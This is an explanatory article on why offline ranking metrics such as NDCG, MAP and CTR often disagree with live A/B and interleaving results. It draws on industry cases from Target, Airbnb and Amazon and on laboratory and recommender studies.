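# Why offline metrics in search and recommendation often fail to predict results with users

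## How search and recommendation systems are scored before and after launch

Search engines and recommender systems both select a small number of items from a large collection, such as web pages, products, films or songs, and rank them for one person. A search engine works from a query the person has typed, while a recommender system usually has no query and infers what the person may want from earlier behaviour. In large services, a fast retrieval stage picks candidates from millions of items, and a slower ranking stage puts them in order.

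Companies that run search and recommendation systems change them constantly and use two kinds of score to decide which changes to keep. An offline metric is computed on stored data, without showing the new system to anyone. An online metric measures what people do on the live system, such as clicks, purchases or return visits. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, distinguish the two by timing. Offline test data exist before the system produces its rankings, so they can't record how people react to those rankings. Online data are produced afterwards by people responding to the rankings.

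Offline evaluation normally comes first because it is fast and puts no user at risk. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an offline check at Airbnb takes one or two hours, while a full live experiment takes weeks. *Offline Evaluation for Information Retrieval* (Kim, Yilmaz and Thomas, 2017) describes the usual sequence as a funnel in which an offline test removes the weak candidates from a large pool and the rest are tested with live users. The funnel works only if the two stages broadly agree. Ideally, the offline test is lenient enough to pass every change that would succeed live, because a change it wrongly rejects gets no live test and the company never learns of the mistake.

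In 2023, Google ran 719,326 quality tests with paid raters, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons by raters and 16,871 live experiments, and made 4,781 launches, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. One change can go through many tests, so these counts can't be used to calculate pass rates. In 2019, Google ran 383,605 quality tests, 62,937 side-by-side comparisons and about 17,000 live experiments, according to Sullivan (2020), *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*. Testing with raters roughly doubled in four years, while the number of live experiments stayed flat.

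Some companies add stages between offline evaluation and live testing. *PEAR* (2026) describes one for an industrial e-commerce search system, called shadow traffic, in which the new system processes real requests while users still see the old results. That project could not replay old logs because of data-access restrictions between regions, so its candidate systems started at the shadow level. Few academic researchers have a live service to test on. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline evaluation.

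### From stored data to relevance labels

A recent change at Target, the US retailer, illustrates how a search system is scored before and after launch. Target's search engine gathers candidate products from several retrieval channels. One matches words, another matches meaning, and others favour new, trending, regional or seasonal products. The company used to merge the channels' lists with fixed weights, the same for every query. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed replacing these weights with a machine-learned model that scores each candidate for the specific query.

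The team's stored data were five weeks of logs of queries, the products displayed and what shoppers did with them. Scoring a ranking on these data requires a relevance label for each product, a number for how well it answers the query. The team based the labels on shoppers' behaviour. A purchase counted as 1, an add-to-cart as the ratio of all purchases to all add-to-carts in the data, a click as the ratio of all purchases to all clicks, and a view without a click as 0. If Target's shoppers make one purchase for every 4 add-to-carts and every 20 clicks, an add-to-cart counts as 0.25 and a click as 0.05. A towel with 10 purchases, 8 add-to-carts and 40 clicks in a week then gets 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 points, and a rival with 2, 4 and 10 gets 3.5. The team then rescaled the points so that the best product for each query got a 4, which gives the rival a 1.

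The researchers trained the model on the first three weeks of records, used the fourth to choose among versions of it, and used the fifth for a final offline check. Splitting by date matters because, if they had split the records at random, the model could have learned from later events and then "predicted" earlier ones. Castells and Jannach give the example of an item that becomes popular. A model trained on later records will recommend it before anyone could have known it would become popular.

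The other source of labels is paid judges. Google has more than 10,000 of them, called search quality raters, who follow guidelines of over 160 pages. In a typical task, according to Sullivan, a group of raters gets a few hundred sample queries and sees two results pages for each, one from the current system and one from the proposed version. For the query "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider how clear the instructions are and look up the author's reputation as a cook. Google uses the ratings in aggregate to compare versions, and they do not feed directly into the ranking.

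Each source has its own weakness. Judges did not type the query, so they have to guess what the searcher wanted. A click comes from the searcher, but Kim and colleagues point out that it shows interest, not whether the page satisfied them. Users also click more on results at the top of the page, whatever their quality (position bias, which has its own section below). Offline tests of recommenders depend on data from the users themselves, because a stranger can judge whether a page answers a query about carrot cake, but hardly whether you will enjoy a certain album. Such data can be explicit, like a star rating, or implicit, like a purchase or a play. Mancino and colleagues note that in implicit data, the absence of a click does not prove dislike, since the person may never have come across the item.

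A company can use human grades and user behaviour for different jobs. In *Retail Product Search*, Sonagara, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe how Target retrieves products by meaning, an earlier stage of its search pipeline. They picked their starting model using 5,000 queries graded by human annotators, then tuned it against a separate set labelled from shoppers' behaviour. They warn that scores on the two sets are not comparable.

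Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models as judges. Their agreement with people on individual labels is only moderate. *TRUE* (2025) found values of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, between about 0.20 and 0.45. Yet replacing human labels with automatic ones changes the ranking of whole systems rather little. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites values of 0.8 and higher for Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on nine pairs in ten. Errors on single documents probably average out over many queries. That would fit the literature review in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), which notes that correlations fall when researchers compare systems on individual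 topics. Automatic labels therefore seem a fair substitute for human ones when comparing whole systems, though, like the human judges' labels, they do not come from real users.

### Turning labels into a score

For example, a system might return five results, of which the second and fourth are relevant, from a collection that holds four relevant items. Precision at 5 is the share of the top five that is relevant, here 2/5 = 0.4. Recall at 5 is the share of all relevant items that appear in the top five, here 2/4 = 0.5. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item, here 1/2, and its average over many queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. These five results form six pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant item, and the relevant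 item ranks higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as a randomly shuffled list would score on average.

Each of these measures discards some information. Precision and recall ignore the order within the top five, MRR ignores everything after the first relevant result, and AUC gives a mistake at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. In this form, none of them distinguishes a perfect answer from a passable one.

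Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, takes in both position and grade. It is a 0-to-1 score that rewards placing relevant items near the top of a list. First one computes the discounted cumulative gain (DCG), by dividing each item's grade by a discount that grows with its position *i*:

DCG = sum of grade(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

Suppose the top three items have grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order. The discounts are log₂2 = 1, log₂3 ≈ 1.58 and log₂4 = 2, so the DCG is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4. The best order of the same items is 3, 2, 0, which has a DCG of 3 + 2/1.58 + 0 ≈ 4.26. NDCG is the ratio of the two, 4/4.26 ≈ 0.94. A suffix such as "@8" means the calculation stops at the eighth item.

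This version uses linear gain, which means the grade is used unchanged. *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026), from Walmart's sponsored search, computes NDCG this way from grades of 0 to 4. Others use exponential gain, which replaces the grade with 2^grade − 1, so 3 becomes 7 and 2 becomes 3. The same list then scores 0.96. The difference grows when the best item is out of place. With the order 2, 0, 3, the linear version gives 0.82 and the exponential version 0.73. Two teams can thus report different NDCGs for the same list. Dividing by the score of the ideal order also hides how good the items are. If a query has only poor answers, a list that puts them in the right order still scores 1.

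Two offline metrics can rank the same systems differently. In *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (2010), Radlinski and Craswell compared versions of a large commercial search engine on about 12,000 queries, for which trained judges had graded the top ten results on a five-point scale. One change, which helped rare queries, scored better on NDCG but not on precision at 5. Radlinski and Craswell guessed that relevant documents dropped out of the top five for frequent queries more often than they entered it for rare ones.

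At Target, Gaydhani and colleagues used NDCG@8 to select the version of the model that would go forward to shoppers.

### Live tests

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current system or a new one and compares outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. In Target's test, each variant received 5% of traffic for two weeks. Conversion, the rate at which shoppers went on to buy, was 2.85% higher with the new model than with the fixed weights, and Target deployed the new model.

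The drawback of live experiments is that they need many users. If 3% of visitors buy something, reliably detecting a change that raises this to 3.03% takes around five million visitors in each group, by the usual rule of thumb. Zhang and colleagues explain that Airbnb's position is harder than most because its users travel about twice a year and search for days before they book, and because each improvement to a mature system is small. Companies are also wary of exposing many people to something that may be worse. Google usually starts a live experiment with 0.1% of people.

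Interleaving needs far fewer users than an A/B test. It is a live comparison that mixes two systems' results in one list and credits the system whose items people choose. In the common form, team-draft interleaving, the systems take turns like captains picking teams. Each adds its highest-ranked item that is not yet in the list, and a coin toss decides which goes first. In Airbnb's version, suppose the current system ranks listings a, b, c, d, e, the new one ranks b, c, a, f, g, and the current system wins the toss. The current system adds a, and the new one adds b. Both would add c next, so c goes in without being credited to either. The current system then adds d, and the new one adds f, so the guest sees a, b, c, d, f. A booking of a or d counts for the current system, a booking of b or f counts for the new one, and a booking of c counts for neither.

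Interleaving needs fewer users than an A/B test partly because each person compares both systems. In an A/B test, one group may happen to contain more keen buyers, which adds noise, whereas in an interleaved list the same keen buyer chooses between both systems' items. For this reason, *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, which reports 75 experiments at Amazon, describes interleaving as a paired test.

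Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, identified another reason: satisfied users leave. A small calculation illustrates it. Let each item from system A satisfy a user with probability 0.6 and each item from B with probability 0.4. The list has two places, and users click the first item that satisfies them and go. In an A/B test 84% of A's users click and 64% of B's, a ratio of 1.3. In an interleaved list A's items get a click from 48% of users and B's from 28%, a ratio of 1.7, because anyone whom A's item has satisfied never gets as far as B's. Now let users look at both places regardless. The ratio of clicks is 1.5 in either design, and this advantage is gone. Iizuka and colleagues proved the general result for a simplified form of interleaving: it beats the A/B test when leaving depends on relevance, and only equals it when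 users examine items independently of relevance. (Their model has no differences between persons in it, so it does not count the benefit of pairing.)

Zhang and colleagues estimate that interleaving needs about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test with similar statistical power, and *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity across ten experiments. When Airbnb tested a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random listing to the top, interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of users, while the A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion. Radlinski and Craswell found in 2010 that, for very small differences between rankers, about 5,000 queries rated by judges were as reliable as 50,000 interleaved result pages with clicks.

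But interleaving can mislead because it compares items side by side, while users of the finished product will see only one system's list. Airbnb tested a ranker meant to improve a secondary objective while keeping bookings level. Bookings stayed level in the A/B test, but interleaving showed a significant loss. The new ranker's listings looked worse beside the current system's listings, which were the most likely to be booked, than they did on their own. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving to choose candidates for A/B tests and bases its final decision on the A/B test.

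### Two gaps, often confused

People who complain that a metric "did not predict real results" may mean either of two failures. The offline-to-live gap is a mismatch between the offline score and a short live test, as when NDCG goes up but clicks or purchases in the A/B test do not. The short-to-long gap is a mismatch between the short live test and lasting benefit, as when clicks go up for two weeks but a year later users are no more satisfied or loyal than before. The two gaps need different evidence because studies of the first treat the A/B result as the truth, while studies of the second test how accurately the A/B result predicts lasting benefit.

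Click-through rate (CTR), which is clicks divided by the number of times items were shown, causes much of the confusion because the same name is used for both an offline and a live metric. A team may estimate from old logs how often people would click on a new system's results, or it may launch the system and count the clicks. Live CTR often also serves as a proxy metric, a short-term measure used in place of a long-term outcome.

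*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a live test that measured scheduled property visits as well as clicks. Between 7 April and 8 May 2026, the experimenters split users evenly between the old ordering and a new one produced by a language model. CTR rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%. The increase in visits is good evidence that the additional clicks reflected more than idle curiosity. It doesn't show whether the short-term gains lead to long-term ones, since both figures come from the same month and few people buy a home that quickly. A later section covers that question, effects that fade as a change stops being new, and statistical methods for forecasting long-term outcomes from early ones.

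### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that an offline metric predicts the live result can mean three things. The first is that, of two systems, the one that scores higher offline also does better with live users. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this directional agreement in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, and report a figure of up to 97% for Amazon's product search. The second is that the metric puts many systems in the same order as live users do, which is commonly measured with Kendall's tau. The third is that the metric gives the right size of effect, so that a company could use it to estimate how many more purchases to expect.

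Consider three new systems, each compared with the current one, and two invented outcomes of the live tests.

| New system | Offline gain in NDCG | Live gain in purchases, outcome 1 | Live gain in purchases, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | +3% | +0.1% |
| B | +0.02 | +2% | +0.2% |
| C | +0.03 | +1% | +3.0% |

In outcome 1, the offline metric correctly predicts that all three new systems beat the current one. But it ranks the three backwards (tau is −1), so a company that relied on it to choose one system to launch would choose the worst. In outcome 2, the metric gets the winners and the order right (tau is 1), but the sizes of the gains are far off. C's offline gain is 1.5 times B's, while its live gain is 15 times B's. A metric can also get the size nearly right but the winner wrong, for example if it predicts a 0.1% gain and the true result is a 0.1% loss.

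Airbnb's comparison of interleaving with A/B tests shows the same split in real data, although both methods are live. Over 29 rankers tested with both, the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates of its size had a correlation of 0.6. These results are decent for choosing what to test next but rather weak for forecasting bookings. The agreement rate should also be compared with a baseline. If four out of five candidates that reach a live test are improvements, someone who always bets on the new system will be right 80% of the time without any metric.

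### Construct and external validity

Two terms from measurement theory help describe what went wrong when scores disagree. Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. External validity is how well a result holds outside the setting where it was obtained.

Target's offline score illustrates both construct validity and external validity. Its labels come mainly from purchases, so it has a good claim to construct validity as a measure of what sells, which was the team's aim. That claim is weaker if the score is used to measure how well products match the query, because a cheap, popular towel may outsell the one the shopper described. Sonagara and colleagues kept their human-graded queries to measure relevance to the topic independently of what shoppers did. External validity depends on which searches the score covers. Gaydhani and colleagues retained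 only queries that led to at least one purchase in the same week, so a gain in their NDCG is no evidence about searches after which nobody bought anything, which may be the ones that most need improvement.

Live tests raise the same doubts. A result from a two-week test on Target's website may not hold during the Christmas season or at another retailer. Conversion over those two weeks is an excellent measure of sales but a poorer measure of whether shoppers were happy with their purchases.

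## Laboratory studies of people searching

In a laboratory study, researchers give people a search task and a search engine whose offline score is already known, then measure how well each person does. Because the researchers set the task and know the answers, they can count how many each person found, which a live service's click log does not record. These studies test the assumption behind every offline metric, that a list with a higher score is more useful to the person reading it.

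Most of these studies take their material from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which supplies document collections, search topics and relevance judgments. Many score engines by average precision, which is the sum of the precision values at each relevant result, divided by the number of relevant items in the whole collection. If only the second and fourth results are relevant and the collection holds four relevant items, the precision is 1/2 at the second result and 2/4 at the fourth, so the average precision is (0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25. The mean over many topics is called MAP. Each relevant item an engine misses lowers its score, so MAP rewards finding all the relevant items as well as ranking them near the top.

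### The first comparisons

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) tested whether people benefit from a search engine with a large offline advantage. On 14 older TREC topics, a method of weighting words called Okapi scored 81% higher on average precision than a standard method. Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students then searched newspaper articles on six new topics, three with each method. One task was to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar and save a document for each. The study measured instance recall, the share of all correct answers (here, countries) that the saved documents covered.

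Instance recall was 0.39 with Okapi and 0.33 with the standard method. The p-value was 0.23, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 23% of such experiments if the two engines were equally helpful. All of the difference came from the Cuban sugar topic. People did no better with Okapi on a topic about declining birth rates, although its offline score there was four times that of the standard method. Okapi also scored lower offline on two topics without people doing any worse with it.

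This experiment is weak evidence that offline gains do not reach users, although later researchers have cited it for that claim. When Hersh and colleagues scored both engines on the six new topics, Okapi's offline advantage was 18% (0.324 against 0.275), down from 81%. Searchers using Okapi also had an 18% advantage in instance recall, about as large as the offline gain, but the experiment was too small to distinguish their gain from zero. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.16. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.06 would have required about five times as much data, especially more topics.

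Turpin and Hersh, in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001), then had people look up answers to factual questions. The two engines had MAPs of about 0.27 and 0.35, and again the number of questions people answered did not differ significantly. But Smith and Kantor, in *User Adaptation* (2008), report from the same data that people with the weaker engine typed three times as many queries to do equally well.

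### How searchers make up for a poor ranking

Smith and Kantor then tested the effect of deliberately degraded search results. They asked 36 people to do 12 searches each on what looked like ordinary Google, and to tag every "good information source" they found. There was no time limit, and the person who found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones would win $40. In searches five to eight, a third of the participants saw Google's results from 300th place down, presented as the top 20. Another third mostly saw the same low-ranked results, with an occasional better list, and the control group saw normal results. Neither group with degraded results differed significantly from the control group in the number of good sources found or the time taken.

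A person who gets a poor list of results can respond in several ways, given here roughly in order of effort. The easiest is to skim more carefully. The engine showed people with degraded lists fewer good sources, but they tagged a larger share of those that appeared on their screens. The next easiest is to read further down the list. In *The Good and the Bad System* (2008), an experiment by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues described below, people found their first relevant document at about the eighth place with the worse engine and the third with the better one.

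If reading on doesn't help, the searcher can try different words. Relative to the control group, the people who always got low-ranked results increased their query rate by about one query every four minutes. As a last resort, they sometimes accepted worse sources. The share of their tagged sources that a judge later rated bad rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group, even though the prize penalised bad sources.

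Smith and Kantor suggest that people with a good search engine may also put in less effort, picking a few of the many good sources they see and then stopping. This would narrow the gap between their results and those of people with a worse engine. An offline metric does not measure these adjustments, because it scores one list for one query and searchers adjust after seeing the list. A ranking error may therefore make a search longer and harder while leaving the final result much the same.

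People may not have fully compensated for the degraded systems, although Smith and Kantor concluded that they were "as successful" with them. People who always got low-ranked results found 0.6 fewer good sources per search than the control group, when the average over the whole experiment was only 1.7. The standard error was 0.4, so the true effect could be no loss or a loss of more than one source per search. The evidence that people changed their behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the change fully made up for the bad results.

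### Wider differences in quality

Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) responded to the early null results by testing a much wider range of quality in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*. They started with a real engine's output and corrected its errors one at a time until the list reached a chosen accuracy between 50% and 98%. Accuracy here is roughly the share of irrelevant text that ranks below the average piece of relevant text. They hired 33 people to find every part of the answer to questions such as which US states hold caucuses instead of primaries.

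The average time per question fell from about 58 minutes with the least accurate lists to 40 with the most accurate, and the share of answers found rose from 0.38 to 0.56. Most of the improvement came at the two ends of the accuracy range. Between 60% and 90% accuracy, the rate at which people found answers hardly changed. The engine's uncorrected lists averaged 62%, so it could become much more accurate without making these searchers noticeably faster. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the lowest accuracy levels contained only hard questions and the highest only easy ones, although Allan and colleagues saw the same trends within each group. Even with nearly perfect lists, people stopped when they had found less than 60% of the answers.

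Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, used lists of search results with mean average precision (MAP) from 0.55 to 0.95. They found no significant relationship between MAP and the time people took to find one relevant document, and only a weak one with the number of relevant documents people found in five minutes. A reader replying to Tunkelang's blog post *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation* (2008), which cites the experiment, objected that the best engines at TREC typically reach MAPs of only 0.3 to 0.35. All the lists in the experiment scored far higher, so its results may not hold at the MAPs that real engines reach.

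The choice of metric is another possible explanation. Suppose ten documents in a collection are relevant. One engine puts five of them in the top five places and misses the others, so its average precision is 0.5. A second engine fills the top ten places with all ten, so its average precision is 1. Someone who needs a single document finds it at the top of either list. The second engine has a higher MAP only because it finds all the relevant documents, which doesn't help this person. Turpin and Scholer did find a significant but weak relationship when they scored the lists by precision at 1, which measures whether the first result is relevant.

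### Matching the metric and the judgments to the task

Scholer and Turpin (2009), in *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, tested this explanation with lists that differed only in their first result, which was irrelevant, marginally relevant or highly relevant. The other nine places always had the same pattern of relevance grades, with a relevant document in second place. The participants, computing students, imagined that their boss urgently needed information. They were allowed only one query and searched until they had saved one useful document.

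Scholer (2012), in *The Psychophysics of Search*, gives the median times the 37 people analysed took to finish: 90 seconds when the first result was irrelevant, 81 when it was marginally relevant and 71 when it was highly relevant. With a relevant document in second place, an irrelevant first result therefore added about 19 seconds compared with a highly relevant one, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). So a metric based only on the first result did predict how quickly people finished, on a task where the first result matters most.

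In the same experiment, marginally relevant first results were not reliably better than irrelevant ones (p = 0.10). Yet TREC usually counts a document as relevant if any part of it would belong in a report on the topic. Scholer and Turpin cite an analysis of 38 topics in which about half the "relevant" documents were marginal. An engine can therefore raise its precision by adding documents that save users almost no time.

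People also differ in which documents they accept as relevant. Scholer and Turpin grouped participants by how they judged single documents in a separate exercise. Nineteen were "generous", accepting more than half of the documents that TREC's judges had called irrelevant. A relevant first result saved these participants only 3 seconds, which could well be due to chance. It saved 16 seconds for the 11 strictest participants and 15 seconds for the 8 whose standards resembled the judges', although the 15-second saving was not statistically significant with so few people. If many users are easily satisfied, correcting a ranking by expert standards will make little difference to them.

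### Sample sizes, time limits and artificial tasks

The strongest evidence that offline scores do predict success comes from the experiment by Al-Maskari and colleagues mentioned above. They ran 56 TREC topics through three engines and kept the best and the worst engine for each topic, which gave average precisions of 0.20 and 0.05. 56 students had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could. They saved an average of 3.4 documents with the better engine and 2.2 with the worse one, and they typed fewer queries with the better engine (3.3 against 4.1).

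Two features of the design favour a positive result. First, no real engine is the best of the three on every topic, so the fourfold gap is larger than the usual gap between actual products. Second, a saved document counted only if TREC's judges had also marked it relevant, so the same judgments were used to score both the engines and the people. When Al-Maskari and colleagues counted everything that people had saved, the totals were 5.3 documents against 4.0, and the relative advantage fell from 52% to 34% but was still significant.

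The advantage was smaller when the engines were more alike. In the quarter of topics with the smallest absolute gap, average precision was 0.03 for the better engine and 0.02 for the other. People saved 2.0 documents with the better engine and 1.6 with the other, a difference that was no longer significant. Al-Maskari and colleagues conclude that many earlier null results may reflect noise, because searchers vary so much in skill and in what they consider relevant that small effects go undetected. Hersh and colleagues' figures fit this explanation well.

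Noise is probably not the whole explanation, since Smith and Kantor's degraded lists were far worse than normal and still produced no significant loss. The experiments also differed in how much they allowed people to compensate for poor results.

| Experiment | People analysed | Could they try new queries? | Time limit | Result with the better engine or list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and colleagues | 24 | Yes | 20 minutes per topic | No significant gain in instances found |
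| Smith and Kantor | 36 | Yes | None | No significant gain in good sources found |
| Al-Maskari and colleagues | 56 | Yes | 7 minutes per topic | About 50% more relevant documents |
| Allan and colleagues | 27 | No, fixed list | None | Faster, and more answers found |
| Scholer and Turpin | 37 | No | Ended at the first saved document | About 19 seconds faster |

In these five experiments, a better engine made a significant difference to what people found only when they couldn't try new queries or had limited time. The experiments used different tasks, so they can't prove that these conditions explain the results, but the pattern is what one would expect if people compensate for a worse engine whenever they can.

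Laboratory tasks may also exaggerate how much people compensate for poor results. Paid participants keep going because the experimenter has asked them to, while someone at home can give up or try another site. An experiment with a few dozen people can detect a fourfold difference in quality, but most changes that companies make to a mature search engine are too small for it to detect. A null result in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence that a small offline gain is worthless.

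### Satisfaction

People can succeed at a task and still dislike the search engine, so satisfaction has to be measured separately. When Al-Maskari and colleagues compared good and bad engines, average precision differed fourfold, but satisfaction changed only from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale.

In *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction* (2007), Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough asked 26 people to search Google on four subjects each, such as a famous artist or a disease. Participants graded the first ten pages from their best query as 0, 1 or 2, then rated their satisfaction with the results. Satisfaction with the ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with cumulated gain (the sum of the ten grades), 0.70 with precision and 0.69 with DCG, but only 0.26 with NDCG.

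The cause was the normalising step, which hides how good the pages are overall. Al-Maskari and colleagues had grades for only ten pages per query, so this step compared each list with an "ideal" ordering of the same ten pages. Ten barely useful pages could therefore score as high as ten excellent ones.

This is a serious objection to using NDCG to judge how happy people will be with the results for a particular query. It matters less for choosing between two engines. If both answer the same query and the ideal DCG comes from a shared pool of graded pages, both DCGs are divided by the same number, so the engine with the higher DCG also has the higher NDCG on that query. If a team computes the ideal separately from each engine's own results, the divisors can differ, and the engine with the lower DCG can end up with the higher NDCG.

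The high correlation for cumulated gain also needs caution. The same people graded the pages and rated their satisfaction, so a generous mood would raise both. They also had to look at all ten pages, so a good page in ninth place counted almost as much for them as one at the top. This may be why the measure without a discount for position did best. Ordinary searchers, who often stop after a few results, might well care more about the order.

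Online metrics, which are based on clicks and other live behaviour, are the obvious alternative to grading pages. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-evaluation of online and offline web search evaluation metrics*, found that both online and offline metrics correlated significantly with satisfaction. Offline metrics did better on pages of ten plain links, while online metrics did better on pages that mixed in other kinds of results, such as blocks of images or news. A likely reason is that grading each document captures little of how a mixed page works as a whole. Pages that open with an AI-written answer differ even more from ten plain links, and clicks may fail there too, because a reader satisfied with the answer has no need to click. Chen and colleagues found that adding mouse hovers, which can register interest without a click, made the online metrics fit satisfaction better.

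## Studies that ranked the same recommenders offline and with users

Academic researchers compare recommenders by first scoring them on stored data, usually by hiding an item that a person chose and checking whether each recommender suggests it. They then show the recommendations to people and check whether the recommenders rank in the same order. They can't count the answers people find, as researchers did in the laboratory studies of search, because a recommender has no task with known answers. Five such comparisons from 2013 to 2020 covered research papers, news, films, video games and holidays. In all five, the order with people differed at least partly from the offline order.

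### Why popular items win offline

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, found that recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy on stored data and the worst with live readers. Live readers responded better to a context tree, which bases its suggestions on the sequence of articles a reader has just opened. It raised click-through rate by up to 35% and the length of visits by a factor of 2.5. The 35% is a gain over random recommendations in longer visits, according to notes on the study by the blogger lukkiddd (2022), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo*.

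Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, describe three weeks of data from the same site. The offline part contains about 227,000 clicks by 188,000 users who browsed without any recommender. In the live part, the site showed each reader three of the 200 most recently visited stories, chosen by popularity, at random or with the context tree. Popular stories did worse with readers than stories chosen at random.

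A recommender that always suggests a popular news story can score well on stored data but attract few clicks in a live test. The story sits at the top of the front page, so many people open it. In the stored data, a reader's next click is often on that story, which makes the recommender's prediction often right. In the live test, many readers who see the story in the recommendation box have already read it, and others will open it from the front page. The box therefore gets few clicks, and some of those only replace visits that would have happened anyway.

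Jannach and Lerche (2017), in *Offline Performance vs. Subjective Quality Experience*, found a milder version of this with video games. They took the game collections of 5,184 users of Steam, an online games shop, hid a fifth of each person's games and tested how well nine methods could predict them. The most accurate was GBPR, which learns from groups of users who bought the same games. On average, two of its ten suggestions were among the hidden games, and its suggested games had 974 owners each in the data. A method that imitated Steam's own "more like this" lists was right less than half as often and suggested games with an average of 346 owners. Even recommending the best-sellers to everyone was slightly more accurate than this method.

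Jannach and Lerche then showed people lists from four of the methods and analysed the answers of 97 participants. Participants rated all four about equally well matched to their tastes, with averages between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. When they ranked the lists, with 4 points for the favourite and 1 for the least liked, the imitation of Steam's lists averaged 2.6 and GBPR 2.5. The only significant difference was between the imitation and the last-placed method, which averaged 2.3. So GBPR's large offline lead disappeared, but the order did not clearly reverse. The set-up may have blurred the differences, because each participant received the recommendations computed for the most similar person in the Steam data. However, the methods kept the same order when Jannach and Lerche repeated the offline test with this shortcut.

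### Predicting a choice and changing it

An offline test of this kind measures how well a recommender predicts what people choose, but the benefit of a recommendation depends on how much it changes their choice. Suppose a news site can recommend either a front-page story or a background article. The numbers below are invented and refer to 100 readers.

| | Front-page story | Background article |
|---|---|---|
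| Would read it without a recommendation | 30 | 2 |
| Read it when the site recommends it | 31 | 8 |
| Reach it by clicking the recommendation | 10 | 7 |
| Additional readers | 1 | 6 |

The front-page story scores higher on both offline accuracy, 30 to 2, and CTR, 10 to 7. But nine of the ten people who clicked on it would have read it anyway, so recommending it gains only one reader, while recommending the background article gains six. To measure these gains, the site has to compare readers who saw a recommendation with similar readers who did not. A live test that compares two recommenders by CTR alone can therefore repeat part of the offline error. At swissinfo, readers mostly ignored popular stories, so CTR did reveal their weakness. Still, Maksai and colleagues argue that measures of a recommender's impact should not count clicks people would have made anyway.

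The same doubt applies to recommendations of things a person has already seen. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, tested 12 recommenders for a month on the website of a Czech travel agency. The best and the worst both suggested tours that resembled those the visitor had viewed in attributes such as destination and price. Their offline scores were almost identical, with an AUC of 0.80 and an NDCG of 0.21 each. But among visitors who had viewed one to five tours, the best had a click-through rate of 1.12% and the worst 0.56%.

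Peska and Vojtas attribute the gap mainly to whether the recommenders could suggest tours that the visitor had already viewed. The better one could, while the worse one was set up to avoid them. The two also weighted a visitor's history differently. Peska and Vojtas cite earlier suggestions that people trust a list more when they recognise something on it. The doubled CTR does not show that these reminders doubled the benefit, because some visitors who clicked may have been about to return to that tour anyway, while others may have given up without the reminder.

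### Good recommendations that count as wrong

Offline and live tests can disagree for reasons other than popularity. *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations* (Beel, Langer and colleagues, 2013) tested recommenders in Docear, a program for organising research literature in mind maps. Docear recommends papers, usually ten at a time, and for this study it assembled the recommenders at random from a menu of options. The offline test removed the paper each user had downloaded last, along with everything the user had added to the mind maps since, and checked whether the ten recommendations included that paper. It used 5,021 mind maps from 1,491 users. The live test delivered 57,050 recommendations to 1,311 users.

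| Options compared | Offline precision | Live CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Match papers by words / by citations | 5.57% / 0.96% | 6.34% / 8.27% |
| Use edited / moved parts of the mind map | 5.59% / 4.08% | 6.28% / 10.06% |
| Use the latest 50–99 / 500–999 parts | 8.20% / 3.10% | 6.91% / 9.21% |
| Describe the user with 26–100 / 101–250 words | 9.87% / 7.31% | 6.75% / 7.21% |
| Use / ignore the weights of words | 14.03% / 11.51% | 16.13% / 13.69% |

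Word weights helped in both tests, and the best number of words to use was nearly the same, but the results for citations were very different. Beel and colleagues remark that anyone who had relied on the offline result would probably never have tried citations with users.

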